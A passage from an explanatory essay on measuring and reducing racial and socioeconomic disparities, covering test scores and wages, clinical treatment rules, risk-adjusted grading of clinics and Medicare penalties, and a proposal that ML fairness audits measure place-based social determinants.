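Unemployment was also higher among the Black men (8.0% against 3.6%), but too few men were out of work for a reliable estimate, so the researchers analysed unemployment only in a younger cohort, first surveyed in 1997.

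Equalising test scores does better than equalising childhood status alone, and nearly as well as equalising both. Equalising years of education does much less. This may be because the racial gap in years of education was small (12.6 against 13.3), while the gap in test scores was about one standard deviation. Keeping pupils in school longer would probably achieve little unless they also learned more.

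The estimates are much less certain than the percentages suggest. The standard error of the −0.14 wage gap is 0.10, so the gap left by equal test scores could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about −0.34. The health gap was small to begin with, so a 137% reduction moved the estimate only slightly past zero. The results also depend on having measured everything that affects both test scores and later outcomes. The measures of childhood status are the mother's education, household income and poverty, with much missing data and nothing on parents' occupations.

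This result would also be hard to achieve in practice, because nobody can assign test scores directly. Schools would have to bring Black pupils, many of them from poor homes, up to the level of White pupils in general, and equal teaching would not be enough to do that. Jackson and VanderWeele suggest ending the link between school funding and local property taxes, or giving more federal money to schools with many poor pupils and large gaps in achievement. They think this may be more feasible in the short run than equalising childhood conditions. They may be right, and schools are well placed to act. But a poor child who learns enough to earn a good wage later has still spent years in poverty, and anyone who thinks that is unjust in itself will want the government to reduce poverty as well.

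### Treating patients according to need

Clinics come much later on the pathway, but they can still affect the outcome. Jackson's 2021 work on blood pressure gives a rule for what equal treatment at this stage would mean. A marginalised patient with clinical need $a$ gets stronger treatment with probability

$$P(D = 1 \mid R = 0, a),$$

which is the treatment rate among privileged patients with the same need. The rule ignores socioeconomic status, which is non-allowable for this decision.

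In an invented example, marginalised patients have more need and get less treatment at each level of it.

| | Privileged group | Marginalised group |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 40% | 60% |
| Treated, if need is high | 80% | 60% |
| Treated, if need is low | 40% | 30% |

Without stronger treatment, blood pressure stays uncontrolled in 70% of high-need and 40% of low-need patients. Stronger treatment lowers each rate by 30 percentage points. The overall rate of uncontrolled blood pressure is then 35.2% in the privileged group and 43.6% in the marginalised group, a gap of 8.4 percentage points.

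Jackson's rule raises the marginalised group's treatment rate from 48% to 64%. This is higher than the privileged group's 56%, as it should be for a group with more need. The gap in uncontrolled blood pressure falls to 3.6 points, and the remaining gap is entirely due to more marginalised patients arriving with high need.

The clinic could close the remaining 3.6-point gap by treating 76% of its marginalised patients, but it would then treat them more often than equally sick privileged patients, which is hard to reconcile with a doctor's role. The gap is a better argument for prevention, and for making schools and governments responsible for it. The clinic can still do more within its role, such as by offering home monitoring to every patient who has trouble getting to appointments.

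If a clinic adopted the rule literally, Ruth and Tom would get different care for the same illness. In the earlier insurance example, privileged patients got stronger treatment 60% of the time if they had insurance and 20% if they did not, for an average of 56%. Under the rule, an uninsured marginalised patient has a 56% chance of stronger treatment, but an uninsured privileged patient still has a 20% chance. Jackson uses the rule to estimate how much a disparity would shrink, and it works well for that. A clinic that wants to act on the result should remove the insurance barrier for everyone.

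### Grading clinics that serve poor patients

Health systems and insurers also have to decide how much of a clinic's bad results to blame on the clinic. Suppose every clinic controls blood pressure in 50% of its poor patients and 70% of its other patients. A clinic where 80% of patients are poor will report a rate of 54%, and one where 20% are poor will report 66%. An insurer that fines the first clinic takes money from the clinic with the harder job, even though both clinics do equally well with each group of patients. If the insurer adjusts for poverty, the difference between the clinics' rates disappears.

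Adjustment can also hide bad care. Suppose 60% of poor patients would have controlled blood pressure if doctors gave them as much attention as other patients, but every clinic gives them less and only 50% do. The adjusted benchmark then treats 50% as normal for poor patients, so every clinic meets it and no clinic's grade reflects the 10-point loss. Adjustment can also hide worse care that occurs only at clinics in poor districts. Few poor patients go anywhere else, so a statistical model may attribute the effect of those clinics to poverty, and the adjustment would then remove it from their grades.

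Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions are a compromise. Since the 2019 fiscal year, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, so hospitals with many poor patients don't compete with hospitals that have few. But if most hospitals in a comparison group do badly, a bad one looks ordinary. Medicare had also planned a bonus, in a separate programme that pays for quality, for hospitals that got good results while treating many poor patients, but it dropped the plan in its payment rule for fiscal 2026. The bonus would have rewarded good care for poor patients without lowering the standard for any hospital, which makes it easier to defend than an adjusted benchmark.

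Much of the dilemma comes from using one number both to judge a clinic's care and to set its payment. Reporting each clinic's results separately for poor and better-off patients would show who gets worse care. Paying clinics extra for patients who need more help would keep them from losing money by treating those patients. Clinics would then answer for how they treat their patients, and the insurer or government would pay for the extra work that poverty creates. Small clinics may have too few patients in one group for reliable separate results, so some adjustment will probably remain necessary.

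### Auditing places as well as groups

Measuring conditions in a clinic or district can identify something an institution can change, which measuring race alone often cannot. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) want machine learning researchers to measure such conditions directly. They define a social determinant as a feature of a shared setting, such as a neighbourhood or institution, that varies largely because of social forces such as policy or investment. If the feature is an average over people, the setting's boundaries must not depend on the characteristics being averaged. School funding per pupil qualifies. They say a postal code does not, because it is only a label and cannot be improved the way the schools or air in the area can.

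People of the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. In Californian census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. People of different races can also share the same polluted neighbourhood, as Ruth and Tom did. Comparing only racial groups hides both patterns. The datasets researchers commonly use to test fairness methods often contain no addresses.

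Tang and colleagues use college admissions to show how compensation by race can go wrong. Minority applicants are more concentrated in a poor region, where preparation for college is worse. Within each region, race makes no difference to preparation. A selective college reserves places for minority applicants, at $\eta$ times their share of the applicant pool. Writing $N_1$ and $N_0$ for the numbers of minority and other applicants, the college then admits minority applicants at

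$$\frac{\eta}{1 + (1 - \eta)N_1/N_0}$$

times the rate of the others. The theorem compares this number with the largest ratio, over all possible cut-offs, between the shares of rich-region and poor-region applicants who reach the cut-off. If the largest ratio is smaller, other applicants from the poor region need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region.

For example, suppose 200 minority and 800 other applicants compete for 100 places, and $\eta = 1.5$. The college admits 30 minority applicants (15%) and 70 others (8.75%). Assume it takes the same percentage of each group from both regions. If 15% of rich-region applicants score at least 80, the cut-off for minority applicants there is 80. When the regions are very unequal, perhaps only 5% of poor-region applicants score at least 80, so the cut-off for non-minority applicants there is below 80. When the regions are more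 equal, perhaps 12% do, and that cut-off rises above 80. Someone like Tom then needs a better score than a minority applicant from a much better school. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the harm becomes more likely as conditions improve. Larger quotas also make it more likely.

The paradox arises in the example because the college sets a separate cut-off for each region. If all applicants outside the minority instead compete for the same 70 places, as Tang and colleagues describe in words, they face one cut-off wherever they live. That cut-off is higher than the one for minority applicants, however unequal the regions are. The college then treats poor applicants outside the minority unfairly at every level of inequality, but progress does not cause the unfairness.

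Tang and colleagues say that the model leaves out racial discrimination within regions and schools. A minority applicant from the rich region may have faced such discrimination, which a quota could offset. Racial quotas have also been unlawful in American college admissions for decades. The theorem is still a reason for caution about any programme that compensates by race for a disadvantage that comes from where people live.

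Their health example uses about 54,000 breast screening records from 2012 to 2022 from OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than White women in the least deprived areas, although the system used the same guideline everywhere. The researchers then simulated 100,000 women in a poor region and 100,000 in a rich one, using national rates of breast cancer at each age. They allocated 10,000 first screenings and counted an early detection if a woman's first screening came no later than the year her cancer began.

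With all the screenings in the poor region and its existing pattern of ages at first screening, there were 1,367 early detections. With the rich region's pattern, there were 1,461, about 7% more. The number of screenings was the same, so the gain came only from women having their first one earlier.

Such an increase is almost inevitable, because an earlier first screening is more likely to come before a cancer begins. The simulation assumes that women keep attending regularly afterwards, so a first screening at 45 counts as an early detection of a cancer that begins at 75. It does not count false alarms or the cost of extra years of screening. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out genetic and other influences on the disease, and say not to read the results as causal claims about structural barriers. The records are better evidence than the simulation. They show a delay among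 women of the same race under the same guideline, which a racial comparison could not have found, but they do not show whether transport, cost or something else caused it.

Tang and colleagues answer two possible objections. The first is that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute, and that existing methods can handle differences between places as they handle differences between groups. They reply that those methods try to make a predictor work equally well everywhere, when the aim should be to find out what makes the places different and change it. The second objection is that the causal effects of race already include social conditions, as mediators or as part of the arrow from race to education. They reply that imagining a change in a pupil's race does not show what better school funding would do, and that neighbourhood conditions need not be effects of an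 individual's race.

The second reply is convincing, and it matches the graph in which history produced both race and status. It also shows why methods built for individuals work poorly here. If enough families in a neighbourhood earn more, the neighbourhood changes, which alters the prospects even of families whose income stayed the same. Tang and colleagues propose comparing outcomes across levels of area deprivation and tracking the differences over time. Such an audit would count Ruth's and Tom's building once, as a place that makes children ill, and would direct attention to the landlord and the housing authority. It could not detect a doctor who treats Ruth worse than Tom, or show that Ruth's family is owed repair, so it works best alongside racial comparisons.
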